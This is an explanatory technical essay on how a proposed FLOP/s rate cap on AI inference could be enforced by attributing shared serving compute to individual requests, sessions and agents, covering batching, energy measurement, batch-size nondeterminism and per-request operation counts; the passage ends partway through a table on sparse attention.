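# Attributing shared AI inference compute to individual sessions and agents

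## What a rate cap requires and how shared serving works

Compute attribution is the division of an AI provider's computation among the users, conversations and programs it serves. It matters to law because of a proposed limit, the rate cap, which would restrict how many arithmetic operations per second one AI system may use while it runs. The rate is measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. To enforce a rate cap, a regulator needs a FLOP/s figure for one system. But large providers use the same group of chips to answer many customers at once, in one pass through one model, and the chips don't label each operation with the customer it served.

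Shared compute can be divided by request, session or agent. A request is one prompt sent to a model and the resulting output. A session is a series of requests in one conversation or task. An agent is software that pursues a task through many requests, possibly in several sessions at once. Someone chatting with a model might send a few requests a minute, while an agent can send hundreds in parallel.

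### The proposed limits

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argued that governments should prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He argued that controlling computation is the best way to do this because the hardware is scarce, expensive and made by a handful of companies. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he asked countries that host AI systems to impose two hard limits: a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the computation used to train a model, and a rate cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on inference, the running of a trained model. He expects governments to adjust both starting values.

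Aguirre wants the two caps together to keep AI from "being too powerful and operating too quickly", and the rate cap addresses speed. He expects that superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups more effective than any human organisation. A limit on training alone would not prevent someone from running a permitted model at enormous scale. He concedes that computation is a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but prefers it because a government can measure it. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* put any model above either limit in the highest of five risk tiers, which bars both training and deployment until an international agreement lifts the cap. A wrong figure could therefore lead to a lawful system being shut down or a prohibited one being left running.

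*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also allow limits on FLOP/s, but for a different reason. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Article VII would let the treaty's technical body restrict how fast chips compute or read memory, so that inspectors can tell permitted inference from prohibited training and other prohibited work. The version at If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the same theme, gives this power to an international agency. Such a limit applies to the chip regardless of whose requests it is processing, so inspectors could enforce it without dividing the chip's compute among users. Scher and colleagues are less sure about inference than about training,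 because they think it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

Current law offers little basis for a rate cap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, a US executive order since revoked, and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that all three attach their obligations to training compute and none to inference. Ansari considers this a gap because a finished model can become more capable when its operator lets it reason longer or draws many answers and keeps the best.

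A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, running at full speed. The treaty text at If Anyone Builds It rates one H100 at 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and dividing 10^20 by 9.9×10^14 gives about 101,000. Aguirre's own rule of thumb, about 1,000 H100s for 10^18 FLOP/s, agrees. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues quote, around $500,000 for sixteen, the chips alone would have cost about $3 billion. Real chips spend part of their time waiting. Scher and colleagues call 50 percent of peak realistic but optimistic for training, and at that level a system would need about 200,000 H100s to perform 10^20 operations each second.

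Aguirre's wording leaves open what the cap applies to. In one place he limits an AI system, meaning connected neural networks and other software. Elsewhere he limits a model or its outputs. If a company runs one system on its own cluster, all three amount to the same thing, and his approximation for steady inference, the speed of the whole cluster, works well enough. On a shared cluster, their rates differ. A popular model might run at 10^20 FLOP/s because millions of people are typing questions into it, though none of them has a fast system to themselves. The cluster's speed would overstate each person's rate, and it would not capture the total rate of an agent that spreads its requests over several clusters.

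The difficulty remains when compute is counted in chip time instead of operations. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) ask AI companies to log all the compute they use for each workload in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). But when a chip processes forty requests in one pass, all forty share the same milliseconds, and somebody has to decide how to divide that time among them.

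Keep the Future Human describes compute as "easily quantified, accounted, and audited" if someone first develops good rules. Aguirre would begin with good-faith quarterly estimates and end with cryptographically attested figures for FLOP and FLOP/s attached to each model output. What those figures could mean depends on how the provider generates each output.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers set during training and arranged in layers that the computation passes through in order. For example, a model might have 70 billion parameters in 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning that each layer represents a token as a list of 8,192 numbers. Nearly every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token requires about 2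 × 70 billion, or 1.4×10^11, FLOP.

That figure leaves out attention, the part of each layer that relates a token to the tokens before it. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) describes attention as a weighted combination of two lists of numbers, the key and the value, that the model computes for every preceding token. Attention takes more compute as the text grows longer, whereas multiplying by the parameters takes the same amount for every token.

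The server handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together in one run through the layers and stores their keys and values in the key-value cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token needs another run through all the layers, during which the server reads the cache and adds one entry to it. With the example model, prefill for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 1.4×10^14 FLOP in one burst, and each decode run takes a thousandth of that.

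Even the boundary between prefill and decode is a matter of convention. In *CoRun* (2026), prefill produces the first token of the answer, while Ramani and Tantawi assign that token to decode. A request with a prompt of n tokens and an answer of m tokens therefore counts as n + m − 1 processed tokens under the first convention and n + m under the second. The difference is negligible for a long request but adds up over many short ones, so two auditors counting those would want to agree on a convention beforehand.

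Only a system that runs a huge number of requests at once could come near a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. A session that generates 100 tokens per second on the example model uses 1.4×10^13 FLOP/s in decode, about one seven-millionth of the cap. On a model ten times as large, it would still use only about 1/700,000 of the cap. The rate of a system near the cap therefore has to be summed over many requests, which are spread across batches that mostly contain other users' requests.

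### Many requests in one step

Providers mix requests because reading the weights is slow. If each parameter takes two bytes, the example model occupies 140 gigabytes, and the chips must read all of it from memory for every run through the layers. A run that produces one token for one user performs 1.4×10^11 operations, or one per byte read. AI chips can perform hundreds of operations in the time they take to read a byte, so they would be idle for most of the run. Processing a hundred users' tokens together requires the same single read but does a hundred times as much arithmetic. A run over everything in the current batch is called a step or an iteration. Ramani and Tantawi write that, whatever the mix of requests, the server loads each layer's weights once per step and shares that read among all the tokens in the batch.

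They also give a formula for how long a step lasts:

T(X) = α + Xδ

Here X is the number of requests in the batch. The constant α is the time a step takes regardless of which requests are in it, and it covers loading the weights, launching programs on the chip and keeping its parts synchronised. δ is the average time each request adds. If α is 10 milliseconds and δ is 0.1 milliseconds, a step with one request occupies the machine for 10.1 milliseconds. A step with fifty requests occupies it for 15 milliseconds, or 0.3 milliseconds per request.

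The time a request adds grows as its answer gets longer. For the k-th token of an answer to a prompt of n tokens, Ramani and Tantawi give the added time as β + γ(n + k), where β is the computing time per token and γ is the time to read or write one token's entry in the key-value cache. Late in a long conversation, the second term can exceed the first.

They tested the model at 224 combinations of load and text length on an H100, with two openly available language models. Its predictions of the average time between output tokens were off by about 5 percent for one language model and 8 percent for the other, and its predictions of the time to the first token were off by 14 and 16 percent. These results are good evidence that, at light to moderate load, a step has a fixed part and a part that grows with the batch. They are weaker evidence for any particular way of dividing the compute among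 requests, because the model treats every request as average. Its parameters also measure time. Loading the weights takes up most of the time in a lightly filled step but involves no FLOP, so the size of the shared part depends on whether a regulator counts operations or something else.

The earliest batching method gathered a group of requests, ran them until the last had finished, and only then admitted new ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the waste with two requests, one that generates 500 tokens and one that generates 10. The short request's slot stays empty for 490 steps. Continuous batching lets requests join and leave between steps. After each step, the server removes completed requests, frees the memory that held their key-value caches, and fills the empty slots from the queue. The *Guide* puts throughput at 1.5 to 3 times that of the older method. *Tackling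 the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026) credits the idea of step-by-step scheduling to Orca, a serving system that Yu and colleagues described in 2022, and reports that production software now uses it by default.

Memory limits how many requests a chip can handle at once. According to *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026), operators set a fixed maximum number of requests per chip, partly to avoid running out of memory. In *LLM Serving Optimization with Variable Prefill and Decode Lengths* (2025), a waiting request typically joins the batch when a finished one releases its cache, and the same batch can hold some requests in prefill and others in decode.

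The table follows three requests through five steps on the example model, on a server with room for only two at a time. Request A is a short question with a 200-token prompt and a three-token answer. Request B belongs to a coding agent and is in the middle of a long answer. Request C, a 1,000-token document to translate, is waiting. Prefill produces the first token of each answer, and the operation counts exclude attention.

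| Step | Request A | Request B | Request C | Tokens processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefill, first output token | Decode | Waiting | 201 | 2.8×10^13 |
| 2 | Decode, second output token | Decode | Waiting | 2 | 2.8×10^11 |
| 3 | Decode, third and last output token | Decode | Waiting | 2 | 2.8×10^11 |
| 4 | Gone | Decode | Prefill, first output token | 1,001 | 1.4×10^14 |
| 5 | Gone | Decode | Decode, second output token | 2 | 2.8×10^11 |

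The agent's request processes one token per step throughout, at 1.4×10^11 FLOP each. Step 4 contains 500 times as much arithmetic as step 3. It takes longer, though not 500 times as long, because step 3 is mostly spent reading weights. Another user's document therefore lowers the agent's operations per second during step 4. *CoRun* also notes that the shape of the computation on the chip depends on which requests run together. Some servers reduce the slowdown by splitting a long prefill into chunks, a technique the paper attributes to a system named Sarathi-Serve. The translation request might then be processed as four chunks of 250 tokens in successive steps, giving the agent four moderate delays instead of one long one.

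The example also shows that two plausible ways of dividing the compute can give very different results. Dividing it by tokens would assign the agent 0.4 percent, because its request accounts for five of the 1,208 tokens the server processes over the five steps. If the provider split every step equally between the two requests, it would assign the agent half of the total, about 120 times the operations performed on the agent's own tokens.

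### Prefix caching, speculative decoding and mixture of experts

Many requests open with identical text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. With prefix caching, the server performs the prefill for that text once and reuses the resulting key-value cache, so later requests use computation it did before they arrived.

Speculative decoding speeds up the answer by drafting several tokens with little compute, often using a smaller model, and having the main model verify them all in one step. The server discards drafted tokens that fail verification, so part of the computation doesn't appear in anything the user receives.

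A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameter blocks, called experts. The number of operations per token depends on the parameters that the token passes through, but in each step the chips must read the weights of every expert that any token in the batch uses.

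## Choosing the quantity to divide

A cap expressed in FLOP/s suggests that a provider should divide operations, but the provider could give a regulator other figures for the same batch. It could report executed operations, which are the arithmetic the chips actually perform, or capacity, which is the arithmetic they could have performed at peak speed in the same time. It could report energy or chip time from its meters and clocks. Or it could follow Aguirre's own accounting method and count every computation on which an output causally depends.

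Capacity is the easiest figure to check, because an inspector needs only the number of chips and their rated speed. It also sets an upper limit on the operations a cluster can execute. Energy can be measured on the chip itself. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, read a cumulative energy counter that each Nvidia chip updates ten times a second. Causal dependence includes work done outside the request, such as the operations another model executed to write part of the prompt. Executed operations are harder to observe than chips or joules, but nearly all of them already belong to a particular user.

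### Why operations separate

The tokens in a step enter each layer as the rows of a matrix, one row per token, and the layer multiplies that matrix by its weights. If H holds the tokens and W the weights, the entry in row i and column j of the result is

Y_ij = Σ_k H_ik W_kj

Only row i of H appears in this sum. Suppose each token is two numbers and the weight matrix has rows (2, 0) and (1, 4). User A's token (1, 2) becomes (4, 8), because 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 and 1×0 + 2×4 = 8. User B's token (3, 1) becomes (7, 4). If B had sent (5, 5) instead, B's result would be (15, 20) and A's would still be (4, 8). Each token takes its own four multiplications and two additions, so we can count A's operations without a rule for dividing the total.

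The chip reads the four weights once for both tokens. Neither user caused that read more than the other, so it can't be separated in this way.

The rest of a layer mostly works row by row too. Normalisation rescales a token using that token's own numbers, and attention combines it with the keys and values of its own request. This separation comes from how people build language models, and other designs lack it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post from Thinking Machines Lab, mentions batch normalisation, which would make each request's output depend on the requests running beside it. If a language model computed averages across the batch while serving customers, its computation would not separate by user.

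Padding complicates the count even in an ordinary model. The fastest arithmetic units on a chip process a block of rows, called a tile, with one instruction. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a batch of 32 rows in a tile with room for 256. The chip still does the arithmetic for the whole tile, so seven eighths of it goes to rows that hold no token. A hardware counter would include those operations, although they belong to no user. The users' figures add up to the total if a regulator counts only the rows that hold tokens, but if padding counts as well, someone has to divide it by convention, like the weight read.

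### One decode step on an H100

Luo and colleagues measured the energy used by a decode step of Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model with about 7.6 billion parameters, on a single H100. At a prompt length of 512 tokens, increasing the number of requests in the step from 1 to 256 raised its energy from 2.66 to 9.15 joules.

At two operations per parameter, each token takes about 1.5×10^10 FLOP, excluding attention. The table lists this count alongside the bytes of weights read, at two bytes per parameter, and the measured energy.

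| Quantity per decode step | One request | 256 requests | Each of the 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.5×10^10 | 3.8×10^12 | 1.5×10^10 |
| Weights read | 15 GB | 15 GB | 0.06 GB |
| Energy | 2.66 J | 9.15 J | 0.036 J |

Energy per request falls about 74-fold from a lone request to a full batch, while operations per token stay the same. A regulator inferring operations from joules would therefore need to know how full the batch was. With a conversion factor taken from the full batch, the lone request's 2.66 joules would convert to 1.1×10^12 FLOP, 74 times what it executed.

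The median decode step lasted 6.70 milliseconds. The curve that Luo and colleagues fitted to the step times starts at 6.68 milliseconds for a step with no tokens, so a step with one request takes about as long as the median step. An H100 running at 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s could perform 6.6×10^12 operations in 6.70 milliseconds, but a single request uses 1.5×10^10, or about 0.2 percent of that capacity. In another step, the server processed a prompt of 7,142 tokens in 158 milliseconds. That takes about 1.1×10^14 FLOP, excluding attention, which is close to 70 percent of what the chip could have done in the time. The share of capacity used can thus differ by a factor of 300 between two steps on the same chip with the same model.

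Chip time is also hard to divide in the 158-millisecond step, because the long prompt shared the step with two other requests, each generating a single token. If the provider divides the time equally, each of those two requests is assigned about 53 milliseconds for a token that would take under 7 in an ordinary decode step, even though the long prompt accounted for nearly all the arithmetic.

Energy depends on the batch even when the requests are identical. *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared serving groups of eight requests together with serving the same requests one at a time. On average, the eight used 1,989 joules together and 8,532 joules separately. The model did roughly the same arithmetic both times, apart from small differences in answer length. Sharing the chip saved more than three quarters of the energy.

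Energy also varies with the hardware and with accounting conventions. When Luo and colleagues spread a model over two or four H100s instead of one, each step became 1.4 to 2.2 times faster, but the same work took 18 to 40 percent more energy. A limit on energy would have penalised that change and a limit on chip time per step might have rewarded it, though the model's arithmetic was the same. The earlier of the two papers subtracts the power a chip draws when idle, on the grounds that no request causes it. The later one includes idle power during the time the chips are serving requests, where it makes up between 24 and 46 percent of the energy. Both choices are reasonable for an electricity bill, but under a cap meant to limit how much thinking a system does per second, switching between them would change the measured total even if the thinking stayed the same.

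### Aguirre's causal graph and the speed of the cluster

In the technical appendix of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre defines the "compute causal graph" of an output O as containing every digital computation for which "changing the result of that computation could potentially change O". He wants accountants to assume, conservatively, that an earlier computation affected a later one if it physically could have, unless they have a clear reason to think otherwise.

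The graph includes the computation used to run the model, train it and prepare the training data. If another AI model produced some of the input, the graph includes that model's computation too, and so on back to a point where a human significantly changed the input. The total is the Output Compute. Aguirre then defines the Inference Compute Rate as the difference in Output Compute between one output and the next, divided by the time between them. Training doesn't inflate this rate, because the same training run is counted in both totals and cancels out.

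This quantity doesn't divide the provider's computation among users. The same training run belongs to the graph of every output the model has ever produced, so the totals for different users overlap and add up to far more computation than the provider performed. This overlap alone doesn't prevent a regulator from using the quantity for a cap, because the regulator compares each system with the limit separately and doesn't need the figures to add up to a particular total. But if the overlap includes work the provider is doing for other people at the same moment, every small user can appear to have a large rate.

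Aguirre's shortcut for steady inference is to use the speed of the whole cluster, but the H100 measurements show that the result can depend heavily on whether "speed" means peak or executed FLOP/s. The lone request executes 1.5×10^10 FLOP every 6.70 milliseconds, or about 2.2×10^12 FLOP/s, and the chip's peak speed is about 440 times higher. For the step with the long prompt, the peak is less than 50% higher than the executed rate. If a company served one request at a time on each of 101,000 H100s, their combined peak speed would reach the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, while the chips would execute about 2.3×10^17 FLOP/s.

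Even if speed means the operations the shared cluster actually executes, the shortcut assigns everyone's arithmetic to each user. This would multiply a user's figure by 256 in a full decode step of Qwen2.5-7B. Whether this is an error in the shortcut or a consequence of the definition depends on whether one user's output causally depends on another user's request.

### How other people's requests change an answer

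In an ordinary model, user B's row never enters the sums for user A, so in exact arithmetic it doesn't affect A's result. But computers round, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which the chip adds the terms. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with the numbers 0.1, 10^20 and −10^20. Adding the first two and then the third gives 0, because rounding 10^20 + 0.1 drops the 0.1, while adding the last two first gives 0.1.

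Thinking Machines Lab found that answers vary because the size of the batch varies. Many engineers had blamed chips finishing parallel work in an unpredictable order, but a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time. A kernel, the program that carries out an operation on the chip, may add the terms of A's sum in a different order depending on the size of the batch, because different arrangements are fastest at different sizes. The number of customers online can therefore affect the last digits of A's results.

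Those digits matter when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large openly available model 1,000 times, with settings that always select the most probable token, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". After such a split, the model continues from different text.

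In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a set of 1,319 school-level maths problems under different loads. Changing only the load altered the answer to 33 of them, or 2.5 percent. Answer length is more sensitive. In their earlier paper, Luo and colleagues found that a request's output stayed the same length across different batches in only 33 percent of occurrences. Otherwise it varied by a median of 36 tokens and by as many as 305, in tests that stopped every answer at 512. On the 70-billion-parameter example model, 305 extra tokens take about 4.3×10^13 FLOP. So although each operation belongs to one user, the number of operations belonging to a user can depend on who else was in the batch.

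*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) documents the same kind of dependence in models that generate images.

Applied literally, Aguirre's definition makes this a link between unrelated users. Changing a number in B's row doesn't affect A's result in that step, but it might change B's next token and end B's answer a step earlier. The batch then shrinks, the serving software selects a different kernel, the kernel adds A's terms in a different order, and A's answer changes at the next near-tie. Because B's computation happened earlier and has a physical path to A's output, the conservative rule puts it in A's graph. B may also have shared steps with C before A arrived, and on a busy server this chain soon includes everyone.

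Requests can also affect each other across machines. Luo and colleagues studied two groups of chips behind a router that sends each new request to the less busy group. When they reconstructed what would have happened without some of the requests, 41 to 50 percent of request pairs changed whether they shared a group. Any customer's request can thus influence which batch a later customer joins. Under the literal definition, the cluster-speed shortcut is roughly right even for shared serving, because everyone's output depends on everyone's computation, so a person asking for a recipe on a cluster that executes 10^20 FLOP/s would be at the cap.

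### Making answers independent of the batch

Engineers can break this chain by making the kernels batch-invariant, which means that a request gets the same result, down to the last bit, whatever else is in the batch. The kernel has to add each request's terms in an order that doesn't depend on the load. In attention over a long text, for example, software often splits the sum over 1,000 cached tokens into equal pieces, perhaps four of 250, to keep all parts of the chip busy, and the number of pieces depends on how many other requests there are. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixes the size of the pieces, so the sum always consists of three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232.

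With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. A test job of 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard settings of vLLM, a widely used serving program, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of eleven on a shared server needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56 percent. It proposes generating tokens with the fast kernels, checking them and redoing those that fail. This avoids some of the delay, but the server has to discard some of its arithmetic.

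Later systems reduced the overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels throughout training and inference and calls the decoding overhead negligible. That is DeepSeek's own assessment, but it indicates that at least one major developer has its own reasons to want batch invariance, chiefly debugging and consistency between training and inference.

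Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant when used alone. Results still depend on batch size because the serving software uses it to choose among kernels. *Detent* fixes the few values that determine this choice and leaves the kernels fast. On four H100s, with models of 30 and 70 billion parameters, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard settings. The deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang, another common serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *Detent*'s low figures require tuning for the traffic, because settings chosen for one type of workload can take more than four times as long on another.

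A different approach fixes the shape of the batch instead of changing the kernels. *CoRun* relies on position invariance, a weaker property than batch invariance. A position-invariant kernel gives a request the same result in any row and alongside any other requests, as long as the number of rows stays the same, so the server pads its decode batches to keep that number constant. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape and reports an overhead of 5.4 to 6.9 percent for groups of four requests on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, where vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the latency. However, padding widens the gap between what the chips execute and what users receive. If a batch always has 64 rows and only 10 hold tokens, the chips perform 6.4 times the arithmetic those tokens need. If the regulator counted padding, a provider that adopted this method to show that its users are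 independent would raise its executed total.

A regulator can't assume that a setting labelled deterministic will give identical results however the server processes a prompt. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the production modes of vLLM and SGLang by comparing the scores a model assigns to each possible next token. They varied the batch, split the prompt into different chunks, exchanged prefill for decode and reused cached text. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in every comparison. On Google's Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. One vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed and in none of 90 when the chunks changed. Qin and colleagues regard these results as limits of scope, not necessarily bugs, because a kernel that is invariant to the batch may still be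 affected by how the server splits a prompt.

They therefore define determinism for the whole system. A system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt, model, configuration and starting state for random token selection produce identical scores and tokens at every position both reach, whatever else the server is doing. Their program, *Vosti*, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they supply a machine-checked proof that covers scheduling and caching as well as the kernels. *Vosti* decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than the standard settings and SGLang's deterministic modes.

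This definition is nearly the reverse of Aguirre's causal link. If a system satisfies it, changing another user's request can't alter what A receives, and A's graph contains none of that user's computation in the batch. Other users can still delay A's answer, which lowers A's operations per second but doesn't add to A's operation count.

### Whether rounding is the dependence that matters

A regulator could require batch-invariant serving and keep Aguirre's definition as written, or it could decide that rounding effects don't count. Calling the effects small would be a poor defense of the second choice, because a difference in the last digit can change a sentence and everything after it.

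The better argument against counting other users' computation is that it doesn't help to solve the user's problem. Thinking Machines Lab says the dependence on batch size doesn't come from information leaking between requests. The other requests affect the user's answer much as a different random draw would, and services commonly select tokens at random anyway. Aguirre wants to limit systems that are too powerful and too fast, and a person whose request shares a batch with 255 others gains neither power nor speed from them. If anything, the larger batch slows the request down. Counting the other requests' arithmetic would raise a user's official rate without changing what the user's system can do.

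The argument for the strict definition is that operators could abuse exceptions. An operator could build a model that mixes rows, let thousands of supposedly separate requests work on one problem inside the batch, and claim that the requests affect each other only through rounding. Aguirre's presumption of dependence guards against this, since the operator would have to give a clear reason to believe the requests are independent.

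Batch-invariant kernels can supply that reason even if the provider doesn't use them for everyday serving. A provider could run its model in a deterministic configuration, place the same request in many different batches and show that the output is identical to the bit each time. If the model combined information across rows, the outputs would differ even with the order of additions fixed. The provider could then return to its faster kernels, under which only rounding connects the users. Such tests can't cover every batch, as Qin and colleagues say of their own, so an inspector would also want to see the model's code.

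The simplest convention for length is to use each answer's actual length. When Luo and colleagues calculate what a group of requests would have consumed without some of its members, they keep every remaining answer at its actual length, because a request's share shouldn't include the effect of changing the length of another request's answer. The same convention suits a cap. If A's answer ran to 400 tokens, A's figure includes all 400, even if a less busy server would have produced 364. The effect on a whole division seems modest. In the earlier paper, recalculating every group as if lengths had stayed constant shifted less than 2 percent of a batch's energy between requests.

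Some mixture-of-experts models are a harder case because each expert has a limited number of places per step. When more tokens are routed to an expert than it can take, some skip it or go elsewhere, so B's token can take the last place and change A's result even in exact arithmetic. Batch-invariant kernels wouldn't remove this dependence, which violates *Detent*'s explicit assumption that each output is mathematically a function of its own input alone. A provider of such a model would fail the test with varied batches, and under the conservative rule B's computation would stay in A's graph.

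B's token affects A's answer only by depriving it of an expert. Counting executed operations handles this easily. If A's token skips an expert, A's count falls by roughly two operations for each parameter of that expert, and a log of which experts processed which tokens is enough to calculate the reduction. Competition for experts changes how many operations A has, but each operation the chips perform on a token still belongs to only one session.

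## Counting the operations of one request

Because each operation belongs to one token, a provider can count a request's operations from its own records without measuring them on the chip. The request log records the numbers of prompt and output tokens and the model version. The model's specification lists the number of parameters, the number of layers and the width. Two terms cover nearly all the arithmetic, one for multiplying by the parameters and one for attention.

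According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the EU's guidelines already let developers count training operations either by tracking their chips or by estimating from the model's architecture, as long as the error stays within 30 percent.

### The parameter term and the attention term

A model with P parameters needs about 2P operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. In *Efficient LLM Inference over Heterogeneous Edge Networks with Speculative Decoding*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the matrices that hold these parameters, with four in each layer for attention and two for the feed-forward network that follows. They estimate that a model of about 3 billion parameters needs 6×10^12 FLOP for 1,000 tokens, which matches 2 × 3 billion × 1,000.

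Attention adds operations that involve no parameters, so a larger or smaller parameter count tells us nothing about them. In each layer, the model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and compares it with the key of every token in the context, meaning the text so far. If the width is d, each comparison takes d multiplications and about d additions. The model then multiplies that token's value by a weight and adds it to the result, which takes another 2d operations. With L layers and a context of c tokens, the count for one token is

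FLOP per token = 2P + 4Ldc

*CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for writing code, counts the operations in attention from the same two matrix products. It leaves out the step between them, which turns the comparisons into weights, because that step takes negligible compute.

For the 70-billion-parameter example model, the formula gives 1.4×10^11 + 2.6×10^6 × c. When the server processes a text from the beginning, the first token has a context of one token, the second has two, and so on. The average context over N tokens is about N/2, which gives

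FLOP for N tokens = 2PN + 2LdN²

Some published formulas use a coefficient of 2 for a single token as well. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025), for instance, gives 2P + 2Ldc. The total is right if c is the length of the whole text, but the formula counts only half the attention operations for a token generated at the end of that text.

The N/2 average also assumes that the kernel skips pairs in which a token attends to a later one. A kernel that computed every pair and discarded half would perform about twice as many attention operations in prefill.

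### A request with 8,000 prompt tokens

Suppose someone sends the example model an 8,000-token document and receives a 500-token answer. If prefill produces the first output token, the server processes 8,000 + 499 tokens. The request reuses no cached prompt text and has no rejected draft tokens, either of which would need its own entry in the log.

| Phase | Tokens processed | Parameter term (FLOP) | Attention term (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
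|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 8,000 | 1.12×10^15 | 8.4×10^13 | 1.20×10^15 |
| Decode | 499 | 7.0×10^13 | 1.1×10^13 | 8.1×10^13 |
| Both | 8,499 | 1.19×10^15 | 9.5×10^13 | 1.28×10^15 |

The request takes about 1.3×10^15 FLOP, and 94 percent of that is prefill. A provider that counted only generated tokens would miss that 94 percent. Leaving out attention would cause a much smaller error for this request, since attention makes up 7 percent of the total.

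Splitting the prompt into chunks changes how the operations are distributed across steps but not their total, because each token still attends to all the text before it. With four chunks of 2,000 tokens, the parameter term is the same for each chunk, but attention rises from 5×10^12 FLOP in the first to 3.7×10^13 in the last. The provider therefore has to log where each chunk starts. If it treated every chunk as a separate text, it would count only a quarter of the attention operations.

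### Why a flat count per token fails

At a context of 8,000 tokens, attention adds 15 percent to the parameter term. At 23,000 tokens, a flat count of 2P, which omits attention, is 30 percent too low. Attention equals the parameter term at about 53,000 tokens. At 131,000 tokens, attention takes 3.4×10^11 FLOP per token, about 2.5 times the parameter term, so the total is 3.5 times the flat count. The error would be largest for agents that keep long histories of files and earlier actions in their context.

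The habit of ignoring attention comes from training on short texts. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* repeats a common rule that the context-dependent compute is relatively small if the width exceeds one twelfth of the context length. For the example model, this rule would allow attention to be ignored in contexts of up to 98,000 tokens, even though attention for the latest token is 1.8 times the parameter term at that length. Narrower models reach that ratio at shorter contexts, because the parameter term grows roughly with the square of the width and attention only in proportion to it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) keeps the attention term because its experiments use small models.

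*Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculated both terms for Llama 3 405B, an openly available model with 405 billion parameters, processing a prompt of one million tokens. Multiplying by the parameters took 8.1×10^17 FLOP and attention took 4.1×10^18. The prefill lasted 77 seconds on 128 H100s, so each chip performed about 5×10^14 FLOP/s, roughly half its rated speed. A flat count, which omits attention, would have given 8 percent of the rated speed.

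### Grouped, sparse and linear attention

Models divide attention among heads, each of which handles part of the list of numbers. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the key-value cache smaller but leaves the attention term, 4Ldc, unchanged. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) points out that these designs keep the full number of query heads, and every query head still makes its own comparisons. Sharing also removes some parameters from the matrices that produce keys and values, but P already reflects that.

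Designers can reduce the attention arithmetic itself by using fewer query heads. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) found that the advantage of fewer heads grows with the length of the context. The d in the attention term should therefore be the number of query heads multiplied by the size of each head. This product equals the width in many models, but an auditor shouldn't assume so.

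Sparse attention compares the query with only some of the context. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two versions, which alternate through most layers of the larger model, V4-Pro. In one, the model compresses every four tokens into one cache entry, and a small component called an indexer scores all the entries and selects 1,024 of them. In the other, the model compresses every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. Both also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

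V4-Pro has 128 query heads of 512 numbers each, so full attention to one entry takes 4 × 128 × 512, or about 262,000 operations. The indexer needs fewer, about 16,000 per entry, because it has 64 heads of 128 numbers each and only makes comparisons. These settings give the following counts at a context of one million tokens.

| Work for one new token in one layer | Entries | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to every token, for comparison | 1,000,000 | 2.6×10^11 |
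| Attention to selected entries and recent tokens | 1,152 | 3.0×10^8 |
| Indexer that selects those entries | 250,000 | 4.1×10^9 |
| Attention to heavily compressed entries and recent tokens | 7,940 | 2.1×10^9 |

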